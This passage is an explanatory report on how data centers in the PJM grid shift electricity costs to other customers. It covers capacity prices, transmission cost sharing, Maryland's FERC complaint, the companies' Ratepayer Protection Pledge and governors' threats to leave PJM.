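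Suppose serving a data center costs a utility $50 million a year, but the contract brings in only $40 million. At its next rate case, the utility can ask the commission to let it recover the missing $10 million from its other customers. It has a reason to offer the discount because a new data center lets it build more lines and earn a profit on them. When the contract price is secret, outsiders can't easily check for a shortfall or tell how common this practice is. The research explains how costs could shift better than it measures how much they have.

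Utilities in PJM's territory increasingly sign transmission security agreements, in which a data center guarantees some of the revenue from new lines. Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) told FERC that these agreements are often confidential, vary widely and leave existing customers with substantial costs. Utility Dive reported in August 2026 that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data center in Illinois. A standard public tariff would reduce both problems, because other customers could see the terms and utilities would find it harder to favor or punish a developer.

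### What a state can do about capacity prices

A data center can pay for every wire it needs and still raise its neighbors' bills by pushing up the capacity price. Ohio's minimum payments don't address this effect. Moody's, the credit rating agency, concluded in July 2026 that PJM's system spreads the cost of new supply across all customers instead of charging it to the new customers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill*). Moody's added that some other US markets require large customers to sign supply contracts that pay for new plants.

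A state could make a similar requirement a condition of retail service. *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed such a rule for all of PJM. Data centers could meet it with batteries. The group thinks batteries could serve them three to five years sooner than a gas plant, at a net cost as little as 20% to 30% higher. The group estimated that the rule would save about $100 billion through 2032, but it assumed the price cap would expire in 2028, so that figure is now too high.

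FERC's October ruling left decisions about cutting power to data centers largely to the states, so a state could also require data centers to sell demand response. At PJM's recent ratios, a 200 MW data center adds about 188 MW to the capacity PJM needs. If the data center agreed to switch off completely in an emergency and PJM counted 92% of that reduction as capacity, it would supply 184 MW, almost canceling its effect on the auction.

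These rules work best if several states adopt them. If only Maryland required new data centers to bring capacity, developers would have another reason to build in Virginia.

A state can also tax data centers and use the money to reduce other customers' bills. Virginia's legislature agreed in 2026 on a temporary energy tax on data centers while keeping their sales tax exemptions, Aton reported. The revenue can compensate households for a high capacity price if the state spends it that way, but the tax doesn't lower the price.

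### How PJM shares the cost of transmission

Transmission makes up roughly 15% of a Maryland household's bill, about the same share as capacity, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Maryland agencies ask federal regulators to reduce transmission profits* (2026). Transmission rates at the state's three main utilities are five to six times what they were in 2010.

PJM divides the cost of major lines among about 20 zones. For lines of 500 kilovolts or more, it assigns half the cost by each zone's share of demand and half by a power-flow study, which estimates how much of the electricity on the new line each zone will use. If a line costs $1 billion, a zone with 8% of PJM's demand and 12% of the expected flow pays $40 million of the first half and $60 million of the second.

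In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to change this method. Its complaint covers three recent rounds of planning, in which PJM approved about $22 billion of projects:

| Planning round | Total cost, $ billion | Maryland's part, $ million | Maryland's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third window | 5.1 | 628 | 12% |
| 2024, first window | 5.3 | 533 | 10% |
| 2025, first window | 11.8 | 839 | 7% |
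| Total | 22.3 | 2,001 | 9% |

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel expects these projects to add $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years. Its *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules* (2026) puts the average household's share at $345, or nearly $3 a month. A study by Synapse for the office projected that Maryland could become responsible for another $5.4 billion of lines built from 2031 to 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the previous 20 years.

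The office blames most of the $22 billion on data centers in other states, especially Virginia. PJM replied that its planners look for the best solution to all the grid's needs together and don't attribute each line to a type of customer. The $22 billion therefore covers all the projects in those rounds, and nobody has measured exactly how much of it data centers caused.

About two-thirds of Maryland's $2 billion comes from the power-flow half of the calculation, which is supposed to reflect who uses a line, so PJM has some basis for saying that Maryland benefits. The office thinks the study misapplies the method and relies on speculative demand forecasts. Lorig Charkoudian, a state legislator who supports the complaint, accepted that Maryland gets some benefit but told Inside Climate News (*FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*) that the state was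 paying "more than our fair share".

PJM used to charge the zones whose power flows overloaded the existing lines. PJM argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026) that this older "causer pays" method had many flaws and might not make large customers pay for the lines they made necessary. It also said that only transmission line owners may propose new cost-sharing rules, so FERC should dismiss that part of the case against PJM. But it urged FERC to decide soon, because the dispute could delay lines that the grid needs.

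Maryland wants PJM to charge the cost of data center projects to the zones where the data centers are. This would protect Maryland households, but it would move the cost to Dominion's zone, where Virginia's households would depend on their own commission to charge GS-5 customers. The office suggests billing the data centers directly as an alternative, which would avoid that problem.

Changing old bills is difficult too. In March 2026, FERC ended an exemption for zones that used very little of a line and applied the change back to 2015. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) objected to recalculating 11 years of costs across the whole region. Maryland's case may be easier because customers haven't yet paid most of the costs it disputes. All but one of Maryland's members of Congress backed the complaint in a July letter (Maryland Congressional Delegation, 2026).

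### The July 2026 objection

In its June order on large loads, FERC told PJM to show that its rules limit cost shifting between transmission customers and make upgrade costs clear, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC expected states to use that information when they set retail rates. On 17 July, consumer advocates from Maryland, Ohio, Delaware, Illinois and Pennsylvania objected that states don't have enough authority to fix the problem.

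The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* (2026) gives the example of a data center that adds 200 MW to peak demand and needs $232 million of new transmission. The utility has to collect $36 million for those lines in the first year. Under PJM's rules, other customers would pay $15 million of that, or 42%. The example leaves out the large regional lines in Maryland's separate complaint.

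A state commission can divide one utility's transmission bill among that utility's customers. It can't move the charge from one transmission customer to another, such as from a cooperative to a competing supplier that serves the data center, and it has no authority over customers in another state. Publishing the costs wouldn't change who owes them, as the advocates correctly say, but it would help a state like Virginia, where one large utility serves both the households and most of the data centers.

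### What the technology companies have promised

The companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026 promised to supply their own power and to "pay for new power delivery infrastructure upgrades to service their data centers". If they kept the second promise in full, they would cover many of the costs that Maryland disputes.

Inside Climate News noted that the pledge lacks the force of a law or regulation. A commission can't enforce it against a company without writing the same duty into a tariff or contract. The pledge's wording also leaves room for disagreement about how to divide the cost of a regional line that serves a data center along with thousands of other customers.

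In an early test of the pledge in Virginia, the companies repeated that they would pay their full costs but opposed making the change immediately. Amazon wanted developers to have the right to pay for their own equipment in return for a faster connection. Others asked the commission to give the new rate class time to work. These positions do not break the pledge, since a company can promise to pay a fair share and still dispute the amount. But they suggest that binding rates will protect households more than the pledge will.

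Some companies have paid for new supply. Microsoft signed the contract that supports the restart of the Three Mile Island reactor, which Reuters reported would reopen in 2027 at the earliest. That deal came before the pledge, so it isn't evidence that the pledge has changed any company's behavior.

### The governors' demands and the threat to leave

Voters hold governors responsible for electricity bills, but governors have no vote at PJM. In 2025, PJM's members voted out the board's chair and another board member. That July, nine governors from both parties asked PJM to let states propose candidates for the two empty seats. Two months later, governors formed the PJM Governors' Collaborative to negotiate with PJM together.

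Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania made the strongest threats to leave PJM. When Reuters asked him in June 2025 whether that was still possible, he answered, "It is." The threat helped him negotiate the price cap, but leaving would be much harder.

A governor can't simply withdraw a state from PJM, because PJM's members are companies. The utilities that own the transmission lines would have to leave, voluntarily or because a state law required it, and FERC would have to approve the new arrangements. The utilities would then need another organization to balance the grid, run a market and plan new lines. Duke's Ohio and Kentucky utilities switched to PJM from the neighboring Midwestern grid in 2012, but moving a state as large as Pennsylvania, which lies in the middle of PJM's network, would be far more complicated.

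State law can be another obstacle. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel says the state requires most owners of high-voltage lines to belong to a regional grid organization. Maryland's utilities could move to a different organization but couldn't operate alone unless the legislature changed the law.

Pennsylvania exports more electricity than any other state, so a separate Pennsylvania market might start with more generating capacity per customer than PJM has. This could lower the state's capacity price at first and raise prices in states that import its power. But transmission lines would still connect Pennsylvania to its neighbors, and plant owners would still want to sell wherever the price was highest. Pennsylvania's utilities could also still owe long-term costs they had already accepted, such as any contracts from PJM's emergency purchase of capacity.

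Leaving PJM wouldn't keep data centers out of Pennsylvania. Amazon has bought a 960 MW campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant and agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the plant's owner, according to NRDC. After leaving, the state would have to decide who pays to replace that power for other customers.
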